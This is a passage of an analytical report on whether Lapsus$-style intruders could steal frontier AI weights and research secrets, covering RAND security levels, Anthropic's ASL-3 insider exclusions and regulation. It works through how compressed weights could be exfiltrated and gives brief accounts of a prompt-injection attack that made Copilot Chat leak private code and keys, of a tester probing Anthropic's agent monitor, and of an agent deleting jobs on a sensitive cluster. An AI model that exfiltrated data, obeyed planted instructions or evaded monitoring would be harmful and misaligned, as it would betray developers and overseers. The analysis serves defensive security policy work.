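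RAND requires more demanding tests of a company's controls at each of the first three levels. At SL1 the company reviews its own systems at least once a year. At SL2 an accredited outside firm must try to break in before anyone treats the system as secure. At SL3 the tests are continuous, and the outside team gets the system's design, its code and a set of employee credentials. Starting with those credentials closely imitates an attacker who has bought a stolen login or paid an employee for one.

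Poor execution would undermine any list of controls, so a company that skips the tests has arguably not reached the level it claims. But somebody has to check, and RAND does not offer its benchmarks as a compliance regime. An outsider who hears that a company has reached SL3 can't tell whether its controls passed a realistic test or only appear in a policy document.

The tests can also miss what Lapsus$ exploited. At SL3 the outside team pays special attention to the weights and the login system that protects them, which makes sense for a study about stealing weights but could leave the help desk and the support contractors untested. In its SL2 benchmark, RAND already asks the security team to run phishing attempts and other opportunistic attacks against its own staff. The team could easily add a phone call to the help desk from someone pretending to have lost their key.

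## Could the same methods reach an AI developer's weights and research secrets?

Lapsus$ stole source code, internal documents and login details. Nobody has reported that it took model weights, but this is weak evidence that weights are hard to steal. Few of its victims trained large AI models, and the FBI saw no activity from the group after September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. What an intruder could steal from an AI developer with the same methods depends on what the developer holds, where it keeps it and how quickly someone could copy it.

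### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken that much from Nvidia. Even if the group exaggerated, a terabyte is not much data for a company network. A gigabit connection can transfer it in a little over two hours, well within the six-hour horizon that one victim's executive attributed to the group.

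A thief can also shrink the file first. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, pointed out that ordinary compression has to leave a model quick to run, but a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of computation to repair afterwards. They tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. They sorted its weights into clusters, stored only a reference to the nearest cluster centre, and repeated the process on the remaining errors. Then they rebuilt the model and retrained it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the number used in its original training.

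After compression to 1.15 bits per parameter and retraining, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was only 1.6 percent lower than the original's. Random weights given the same retraining did no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge came from the compressed file, not the retraining.

At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would fit into about 144 gigabytes, a seventh of its size at one byte per parameter. This is a long extrapolation, since the tested model is more than 600 times smaller. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress even better, but their evidence for the largest model they examined is how closely the restored weights matched the originals, not how well the restored model worked.

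| Speed available to the thief | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 144 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 1.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days |

Size therefore protects the weights only if the developer restricts how fast data can leave. The thief then has to stay unnoticed for days or weeks, which Lapsus$ seldom tried to do. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance p of detection each day, so a thief who needs T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. If p were 5 percent (an invented figure), a thief copying the full terabyte at 1 megabit per second would succeed less than 1 percent of the time, but one copying the compressed version would succeed about half the time. A developer that based its limit on the size of the full file would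 greatly overestimate its protection.

### What stands between a stolen login and the weights

These calculations start with an attacker who has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights. For a group like Lapsus$, getting that far would probably be the harder part. Developers can keep the weights on a few central servers and give staff only an interface that accepts questions and returns answers, with no command for reading the weights file. An intruder with an ordinary employee's login could then use the model but not copy it. A few contractors at data-labelling firms gained unauthorised use of one of Anthropic's most capable models in this way in 2026 but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

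Some employees need access to the weights, and a developer can require other people to approve it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a rule. The employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. A successful call to the help desk, or one bribed worker, would get an intruder only partway through this process.

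The two-person rule works only if the second person examines the request. Lapsus$ got past MFA by sending prompts until an employee accepted one, and a colleague who approves many routine requests might approve a false one without checking it. An intruder who controlled the approval system might not need a colleague's approval. Lapsus$ took full control of some victims' cloud accounts and removed every other administrator.

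A cap on outgoing data still helps when those controls fail, because it applies to everyone. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used. In Filan's 2024 podcast interview *30 - AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Ladish, who had helped build Anthropic's security team, favoured a physical limit on the cable. Such a limit relies on as little software as possible, so an intruder has less to subvert. In May 2025, Anthropic called its own caps preliminary and expected to lower them until it would be very hard to copy the weights before someone noticed.

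A data centre that serves customers cannot block all outgoing data, because it has to send them responses. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical text user receives ten pages of 500 words a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. A million such users would receive about 30 gigabytes a day, so a terabyte is more than a month of the whole service's text output. Images, voice and video are far larger, and a thief could hide stolen data inside them.

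*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a stricter arrangement for the most capable models. The strong model would send only short, size-limited answers to a weaker model, which would write the full reply for the customer. The operator could then set a very low cap on the data leaving the strong model. The paper acknowledges that strict caps can harm legitimate users, so a developer would have to decide how much quality or convenience to give up.

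### Where developers keep the weights

RAND's SL2 benchmark requires developers to store weights only on servers. But Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force on SL5, said in the talk *Security* that researchers at AI developers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though the practice would probably decline. A copy on a laptop is outside the data centre's cap and may be outside the approval system too. Attackers could reach it with the password-stealing malware and remote control that Lapsus$ used successfully.

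Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, while some were much less secure. A year earlier, Ladish had also placed the leading companies between SL2 and SL3, and named Lapsus$ as an example of a non-state group that might get into some of them. Both estimates were personal impressions, and developers have had time to improve since. A company between those levels would have many of the defences against stolen passwords but might lack defences against paid insiders.

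The weights are also stored outside the developer's own premises. Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a developer's weights can be no safer than the companies that host them. Claude was available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions, and Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host it too, so Habryka inferred that copies of the weights sat in many ordinary data centres. The post was mainly about theft ordered by a senior executive at one of those hosts, which has little in common with Lapsus$. But each additional host also adds administrators, help desks and contractors, and Lapsus$ often reached a company through its suppliers.

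Anthropic's deputy head of security, Jason Clinton, replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment. Its 2025 report lists its requirements for hosts, including MFA, protection against insiders and approval controls for deploying models. Outsiders cannot easily check how well each host meets them, and Clinton declined to discuss particular partnerships.

Nobody has published a firm count of the people who can reach the weights. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people, including the hosts' staff, had some access to systems that process them. In the replies to Habryka's post, another Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access, and thought fewer people had it there than inside Anthropic. Both could be right, because someone may be able to log in to a machine without having permission to read the weights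 on it. The larger group also matters because Lapsus$ specialised in turning limited access into broader access.

### Why research secrets are easier to take

Ladish told Filan that source code is much harder to secure than weights and probably matters more for catastrophic risk. Many more people have to read and edit it, and a thief could use it to train a stronger model without the original developer's caution. Training code is also so small that no practical cap on outgoing data would stop its theft. At 1 megabit per second, the 37 gigabytes that Lapsus$ posted from Microsoft would take about three and a half days to copy, but a megabyte of training code would take eight seconds.

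Interrupting a theft also helps less when the target is code rather than model weights. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so a developer that cuts off the copying halfway has probably avoided most of the harm. But half of a code repository may still contain the one file that matters. Microsoft stopped Lapsus$ mid-operation, and the group still published code from more than 250 projects.

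An attacker can learn some secrets without stealing a file. Participants in RAND's study of algorithmic insights told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Such ideas are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

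AI developers record research secrets in the same kinds of code repositories, documents and chat channels that Lapsus$ searched for passwords, so a similar search could turn up the research as well. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, contain an unprotected secret such as a key. If a developer's private code had the same rate, a team that made 2,000 changes a week would expose 11 such secrets a week.

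An internal AI assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may reveal parts of it to an employee who isn't allowed to open them, so an intruder with a stolen low-level account could ask the assistant for code instead of searching for it. The RAND study cites a 2025 demonstration against GitHub's Copilot Chat, in which researchers used planted instructions to make the assistant leak code and access keys from private repositories.

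### What RAND's experts said about insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gathered evidence from 20 experts, ten of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten of whom contributed separately. Participants filled in worksheets beforehand, and eight experts gave longer interviews. The panel included four security engineers, four security leaders, three hardware specialists, and three specialists in attacks that use human intelligence, meaning the recruitment, deception or questioning of people. Only one expert had expertise in AI research, and only one in AI safety. The panel therefore had little direct experience of how AI researchers share ideas, though it knew a lot about how attackers operate.

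The study lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories. It takes 38 from RAND's work on weights and adds six. The additions are leaks by former employees, elicitation (drawing out secrets during a seemingly innocent conversation), surveillance from inside a building, surveillance from outside it, reading over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

Participants rated human intelligence threats, and other weaknesses in staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every attacker class from OC1 to OC5. This seems to contradict RAND's 2024 scores for weights, which gave bribery a 1 for both OC1 and OC2. The difference may arise because the study's examples of methods open to every class include social engineering, exposed credentials and former employees, but not bribery or extortion. An attacker can learn secrets without paying anyone if, for example,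 a researcher says too much at a conference. The finding is good evidence that a persuasive amateur can obtain research secrets, but not that an amateur can bribe an insider.

The scores may not be comparable with those from 2024. According to the study's description of its method, experts judged whether each attack was feasible, and RAND converted their combined answers to a five-point scale. Elsewhere, the study describes ratings from 1 to 5. If the scores came from yes-or-no answers, a 5 would mean that nearly all the experts thought an attack was feasible, not that it would succeed more than 80 percent of the time.

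The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each matched to the attacker class of the same number. Every level includes the protections for weights at that level, so even ISL1 includes MFA. The table gives examples of the protections RAND adds for insights and how each set would affect an intruder with one employee's login.

| Level | Examples of added defences | Likely effect on the intruder |
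|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection; security software on important devices | The company may notice, but the login still opens whatever the employee could open |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; access according to role | The login opens fewer projects |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments; monitoring for unusual employee behaviour; limits on screenshots and copying | Collecting material from several teams becomes harder and more noticeable |
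| ISL4 | Cryptographic separation of compartments; two people needed to open the most sensitive insights | Even an administrator's login in one compartment does not open another |
| ISL5 | No remote work on insights; nobody works in more than one top compartment | A login from outside no longer reaches the most sensitive material |

Compartments, which divide research so that no single person or account has all of it, appear throughout the list. The experts strongly agreed that they were the basis for protecting insights. A developer can put a weights file behind strong barriers, but to protect insights it has to decide who may know what, even though researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different teams.

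The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. They disagreed about costly physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Most people from intelligence agencies considered these essential, but some cybersecurity specialists doubted them. The experts also disagreed about whether the strongest measures were worth the lost productivity, though both sides generally accepted that the measures improved security and were expensive. A developer worried mainly about groups like Lapsus$ can ignore much of this disagreement, because it concerns defences against states.

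An AI developer can't entirely avoid the dispute over restricting what its staff can read. Formal compartments and an insider programme first appear at ISL3, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the restrictions to become noticeable in daily work. Thiergart warned that the strict compartments typical of secret US government programmes would reduce productivity too much at AI companies. The informal sharing rules at ISL2 are much less disruptive, and they would have limited what Lapsus$ could read from an ordinary account. But they depend on each team remembering to restrict its own documents and channels.

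### How far the Lapsus$ record carries over

The group's habits suited stealing code better than stealing weights. An intruder in a hurry, like the smash-and-grab raiders in the Cyber Safety Review Board's account, might copy thousands of research files without recognising the one that describes a new training method. To take weights from a well-run developer, the same intruder would have to find the right server, get through an approval process and perhaps copy data slowly for two weeks. Lapsus$ boasted, and a group that did so on the second day of a 13-day copy would probably leave with a useless fragment of the weights.

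Working in haste hinders attackers less if they publish everything they steal. If Lapsus$ had posted an AI developer's code without understanding it, rival researchers could have taken their time searching it.

The record doesn't include a count of failed attempts, so it can't be used to estimate the odds of a break-in at an AI developer. Developers also now use some of the defences that worked best against the group. Anthropic's 2025 report says that the company uses hardware keys for MFA and allows only approved programs to run on its devices. These measures would defeat or hinder several of the group's favourite methods. The report also says that Anthropic was still reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls, which an intruder would look for.

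AI developers also differ from a company like Microsoft in size and how fast they grow, which could help or hurt them. At a small company, the person who handles password resets may recognize the caller's voice, but fast growth removes that advantage. Ladish said Anthropic's security team had grown from two people when he joined to 30 by 2024, and the following year the company reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked on security or related tasks. More security staff can run better controls, but a fast-growing company also has more new employees who do not yet know which requests are normal.

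Researchers' work habits also give attackers openings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers may work at home, in shared offices and at conferences, and that research teams often put working software and collaboration ahead of installing updates promptly. Developers also rely on outside firms to label data and test models. Those firms' workers may not have the broad access that Okta gave its support contractor, so the Okta case applies only where a developer has given contractors similar tools.

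A successful theft could do much more harm than the 2022 breaches, because a company can't recall weights that strangers have downloaded in the way that Okta could suspend a contractor's account. Meta gave researchers the LLaMA 1 weights on request, and within a couple of weeks someone had leaked a link that let anyone download them. When Meta later released LLaMA 2 with safety training, Ladish and colleagues removed that training for less than $200.

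Other safeguards, such as filters, run outside the weights. Anthropic's invitation-only Mythos 5 has the same weights as its public Fable 5, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website. Fable 5 has more filters. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, with no filters.

This makes the thief's motive unusually important. A spy agency that stole a frontier model would probably keep it secret, to preserve its advantage and hide its methods, whereas Lapsus$ published what it took. If the group had stolen and published a trillion-parameter model, its members could hardly have afforded the servers to run it at scale, but every state, company and criminal gang that could afford them would have been able to download it. An attacker with little use for the weights could spread them more widely than a much stronger one.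 Brown and colleagues found that developers can cheaply add a hidden watermark to the weights, which could help prove where a stolen copy came from but could not be used to recover it.

The developer would not bear all of that harm. Ladish thought OpenAI would survive the theft of GPT-4's weights because it would train the next model. He therefore thought AI companies have stronger reasons to release products than to pay for the security the public might want.

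A stolen training method loses its value once others discover it or something better replaces it, which may take weeks or years. Stolen weights also lose commercial value as newer models come out, but a model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack can still do so after newer models have surpassed it.

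## Which attackers do AI developers say they can keep out?

Developers that name the attackers they plan for generally promise to keep out criminal groups, which would include Lapsus$. They promise less protection against employees who can reach the model weights, and a group like Lapsus$ could bribe or impersonate those employees. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed list of attackers, including those it does not claim to stop.

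### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic calls its stronger set of safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which does not correspond to RAND's SL3. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company plans to maintain or improve these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Weaker models get less protection. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic did not require ASL-3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its main commercial models.

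The security half of ASL-3 aims to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". When Anthropic activated it in May 2025, the company divided attackers as follows:

| Attacker | Status under ASL-3 |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | In scope |
| State-sponsored groups using broad, untargeted techniques | In scope |
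| "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights | In scope |
| "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it | Out of scope |
| Insiders working for a state | Out of scope |
| State-sponsored groups that specifically target Anthropic | Out of scope |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new attacks using zero-days | Out of scope |

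Anthropic's promise would cover Lapsus$, since it was a criminal group with no known state ties or zero-days, but the promise applies only to model weights. Anthropic protects its research secrets under a wider security programme, and this list of attackers does not apply to that programme. Those secrets would be the easiest thing for a hurried intruder to take.

Several of the controls would make a stolen login less useful. By February 2026, Anthropic allowed only approved company devices to log in to systems containing weights and required privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. Its systems also rejected sensitive operations from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials. Lapsus$ often used bought passwords from rented servers, which would not be enough to get past these controls. Someone who took control of an approved computer, as in the Okta case, might get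 past the device and network checks, at least until the next login.

Outsiders can't tell how complete these controls are. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic listed ten controls on the weights that month and redacted its caveats on six of them, without saying which six.

### How the exclusion of insiders grew

According to Anthropic's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026), its non-binding plans for ASL-3 in October 2024 included a structured insider threat programme, simulated insider attacks and fake model weights as bait for intruders. At that time, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from the attackers it aimed to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

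On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state backs them. The company described this as a minor revision, but it matters for a group like Lapsus$ because the new exclusion, unlike the earlier one, covered an employee who had access to the weights and sold a copy to criminals.

In the changelog to its policy, Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address did not justify protection against these insiders. Its concern about weapons was that large numbers of people would use a model without safeguards, which it thought was more likely to happen through jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions, than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. Its concern about AI research was mainly that a model might sabotage the company's work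 from inside, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

The argument about weapons is weaker if the thief publishes the model, as a group like Lapsus$ might. Theft is less likely when few groups or people could carry it out, but that doesn't limit how many people can use a published copy.

Anthropic changed the wording in the same month that it activated the standard, so some critics suspected that it could not meet the earlier version. The company's later explanation partly supports this suspicion. In 2025, Anthropic had argued only that protection against sophisticated insiders and advanced state attackers was unnecessary, but in February 2026 it wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both explanations can be true, but the earlier one gave Anthropic no reason to build this protection, and the later one suggests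 that it may be trying to.

By August 2026, Anthropic was also arguing that no frontier developer met this bar, according to the commentary on its August report. That may well be right. If so, customers and governments can't get this protection by choosing another company.

### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic classifies insiders by their access, not their skill. A researcher who can request access to the weights is a "sophisticated" insider even if they know nothing about hacking, while an expert hacker in the sales department is a "basic" one.

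This makes ASL-3 hard to compare with RAND's levels. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior researcher, who would probably count as sophisticated under Anthropic's definition. ASL-3 therefore covers the outside attackers in OC3 but probably not this insider.

In November 2025, Habryka and Anthropic staff disagreed about whether "insider" also covers people at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and Habryka argued that this had to include any such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka says Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied privately that the May 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. The exclusion does so only if cloud company executives count as Anthropic insiders.

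Another Anthropic employee defended the broad meaning in the public discussion. The employee argued that people with authorised access are hard to guard against for much the same reasons whoever employs them, and that Anthropic has its own interest in keeping that group small and vetted. The employee also thought that the main danger from models of that generation came from individuals and small terrorist groups, so stopping most opportunistic thieves was enough.

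Habryka replied that readers outside the company had understood the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, or at most its contractors. They had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, not the thousands Habryka thought the broad reading covered. Habryka suggested an explicit exception for the major cloud companies, or a different word.

Habryka has the better case on wording, because Anthropic's list of attackers in scope refers to "internal employees" and covers outside hosts separately. The Anthropic employee promised to push for clearer language, but the company's February 2026 report still defined sophisticated insiders only by their access, without specifying who employs them.

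Vendors that do not host the weights pose a different problem. Anthropic's baseline safeguards, ASL-2, require regular reviews of suppliers' security, but suppliers still decide whom to hire. According to the commentary on the August report, roughly 50,000 people gave feedback on Anthropic's models through outside firms, and only those firms had vetted the workers. From May 2025 to April 2026, these workers used the models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have flagged.

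For almost a year, a safeguard that Anthropic had announced did not apply to a large group of outside workers. The Next Web considered this the most serious disclosure in the August report. The lapse did not expose any weights, and a later review of stored conversations found no evidence of concerning misuse.

### When an outsider recruits or impersonates an insider

Anthropic lists criminal groups and insiders as separate attackers, but Lapsus$ was a criminal group that used insiders. The table shows how the ASL-3 wording most naturally applies to five things such a group might do.

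| Action by a criminal group | Likely status under ASL-3 |
|---|---|
| Takes over the account of a support worker who can't reach the systems that process the weights | In scope |
| Bribes the support worker | In scope, since both the group and the worker are |
| Takes over the account of a researcher who can request access to the weights | Probably in scope, since the researcher is only a victim |
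| Bribes the researcher | Unclear, since the group is in scope but the researcher is not |
| Bribes a technician at a cloud company that hosts the weights | Unclear; out of scope if the technician counts as a sophisticated insider |

The distinction between insiders and outside attackers is hardest to draw when an attack uses a researcher's access. During the attack, the company may see a real employee on an approved device asking for something they are allowed to request, whether the researcher has sold their access or lost control of their computer. Security staff have to respond before they know which happened. After a theft, the developer could describe it either as a failure to stop criminals or as an attack it never promised to stop.

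The distinction matters for some defences, since a hardware key stops an impostor with a stolen password but not an insider who willingly sells access. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve access to the weights helps in both situations. Anthropic therefore still has defences against the sophisticated insiders it excludes from its promise, but it does not claim that those defences are good enough.

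If an attacker needs two corrupt people, requiring a second approver is a strong barrier when the excluded group is small and a much weaker one when it is large. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person with access has a 1 percent chance of being willing to sell it. Among 50 people, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one is willing, but only a 9 percent chance that at least two are. Among 2,500 people, many are almost certainly willing.

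Finding those people is risky for the attacker, because someone may report the offer. If each person approached has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that none of 20 people does is only 12 percent. Lapsus$ avoided much of this risk by advertising publicly and letting willing employees come forward. A developer can't count on unwilling employees to report this kind of recruitment, because the attacker never has to approach them.

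### What Anthropic plans for more capable models

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. In the current policy, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

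RAND's levels appear only among the recommendations. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds: when a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and when a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of misuse. The gap between the plan and the recommendation is wide, because ASL-3 excludes from its scope states that target the company, while SL4 is meant to withstand most of their ordinary operations.

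The recommendation for automated research also goes much further on insiders. Under it, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should not gain a significant ability to cause catastrophic harm. The controls would apply to employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO". If Anthropic followed this recommendation, the distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders would no longer matter.

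Anthropic does make some conditional commitments to delay development. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such arguments, it will delay as needed to match them. Outsiders can't easily verify either condition, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one applies.

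Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out its nearer-term public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also says its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The model that warrants SL4 could therefore arrive before the company finishes these improvements.

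To address insider threats, Anthropic also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027, with AI systems searching them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. It was still some way from this goal in August. The commentary on its August report describes an employee whose use of AI the company did not log, and who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company learned of the problem only when one of the agent's helpers deleted a large number of jobs. If a criminal had taken over such an employee's account, their use of AI would also have gone unlogged.

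Anthropic has also changed its expectations about isolated networks, which have no connection to the internet and would make remote theft much harder. In May 2026, it doubted that they would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow down work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic's roadmap limits all of these promises. The company commits to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they are now, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is realistic, given that attackers keep improving, but it means Anthropic could keep its promise even if a class of attacker that was once unable to steal the weights became able to.

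### What other developers name

Other leading developers give less detail about attackers. They revise their policies often, and the descriptions here are of versions published in 2025.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses RAND's security levels instead of listing attackers. It recommends SL2 for models that reach its danger thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Google presents these as minimum levels for the whole field.

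This makes Google's recommendations easier to compare with an attacker's abilities, but SL2 leaves out insiders, a gap Lapsus$ could have used. Google could therefore follow its recommendation for a model that helps people build weapons and still have no plan for an employee who takes a bribe. The company may well do more in practice, since it has defended itself against state attackers for many years.

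OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) lists types of control, including restricted access, MFA and regular outside audits. It does not cite a RAND level or specify which attackers are in or out of scope, so readers cannot tell whom OpenAI expects to stop.

xAI made a very broad claim in its Risk Management Framework (August 2025), where it described its security as sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. Taken literally, that covers Lapsus$, the largest crime syndicates and a researcher who sells a copy of the weights. Anthropic's exclusions make its promise narrower, but they also make it more informative, because xAI's sentence gives no hint of where its defences might fail.

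Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) does not name any classes of attacker. For its most dangerous category of model, Meta promises to protect against hacking and theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves the company to judge how much security is too expensive.

### What the rules require

GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The rules make some voluntary practices mandatory but still let developers choose much of the content.

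The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. A company that signs this chapter must set a security goal stating which attackers its defences are meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside attackers without state backing. The measures listed in the code include background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights.

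The code does not exempt insiders with access to the weights, so a signatory that planned only for "basic" insiders would have trouble meeting its plain wording. Signatories could still dispute how much protection is enough, because the code requires a goal concerning insiders but doesn't set a RAND level or a success rate. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but have to demonstrate their compliance in another way.

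California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The law does not set a minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by accurately describing modest defences.

The law is stricter about false promises, prohibiting large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Its duty to report incidents is narrower, because theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Under this rule, criminals could steal a model's weights and the developer would not have to tell the state until someone was injured or killed.

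Anthropic says in its voluntary policy that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, and its *voluntary commitments* page lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the policy. A change to one document therefore does not automatically change the other. Anyone who wants to know what the company could be penalized for has to read the compliance framework, though most of the public argument about insiders has been over the wording of the voluntary policy.

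### Who checks the claims

Developers make most of these claims about themselves. The main outside checks on Anthropic's security are audits and simulated attacks. ASL-3 requires plans for independent experts to review the company's threat model, for auditors to test a sample of its controls, and for well-known specialists to try to break in. In 2025, Anthropic reported that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its initial design. It also held several standard security certifications. These are useful evidence that the company manages security systematically, but they do not show that a particular class of attacker would fail.

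Anthropic's current policy adds two kinds of outside review. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Outside reviewers may also examine the company's risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. These reviewers see versions with few or no redactions, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and may publish their criticisms.

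This review of the risk reports is required only when a report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the public version omits information an outsider would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees parts of Anthropic's governance, may also request one. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and urges it to do so next time. Under the policy, reviewers should have experience testing models for dangerous abilities, but they may know little about help desks or stolen logins.

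A more general charge is that developers change their rules when the rules become inconvenient. thezvi expects Anthropic and its competitors to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that being able to do this takes away much of a commitment's value. Anthropic answers that detailed lists written in advance proved too rigid, and that strong arguments about risk are a better guide than fixed controls. Flexibility is useful when threats change quickly, but it makes outside checks harder, because an auditor can more easily test whether a control exists than whether an argument is good enough.

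Outside testers can find problems that a company has missed. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to the commentary on the August report, the tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed only some of them by then. The test concerned misbehaving AI rather than thieves, but a similar exercise could start with a bought login. In October, Anthropic said it had recently committed to embedding independent evaluators inside the company, with deeper access than outside testers usually have.

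A second RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examines how to make such checks reliable. The researchers studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They found that effective regimes need a capable body in charge, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Companies were more likely to leave gaps in their security when any of these was weak. The study also compares four options for AI.

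| Approach | How anyone would check | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set and enforced by government | Audits, inspections, government break-in tests, incident reports and protected whistleblowers | High | High |
| Approval to sell AI to the federal government | Outside audits, regular scans for flaws and incident reports | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by industry | Outside audits, regular scans for flaws and incident reports | Medium to low | Low |
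| Self-regulation with government help | No formal regime | Low | Low |

These ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and Mitch and colleagues do not recommend one option for every situation. They think the case for government enforcement depends on whether frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and whether companies have enough commercial reason to prevent it. Strict rules could also slow innovation and keep small firms out. Companies might cooperate more willingly with an industry scheme, and it might draw on better technical knowledge, but its members would be tempted to keep the requirements easy.

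Of the three compliance regimes, only the government option would have officials try to break in themselves. It is also the only one that requires protection against states, which Anthropic's ASL-3 excludes. Against an attacker like Lapsus$, the officials' independence in choosing what to test may be more useful. An auditor who checks a developer only against its own policy has no reason to find out what happens when an insider whom the policy excludes takes a bribe.

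## Have attackers of this kind breached AI companies since 2022?

Since 2022, intruders have broken into several AI companies and their suppliers, often using inexpensive methods. They have taken source code, login credentials, customer records and research details. The only known case involving model weights was at NovelAI, a small image-generation service, and no confirmed case involved a frontier model's weights. Few of these intruders have any known connection to Lapsus$, although one group used its name.

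### The people and the name

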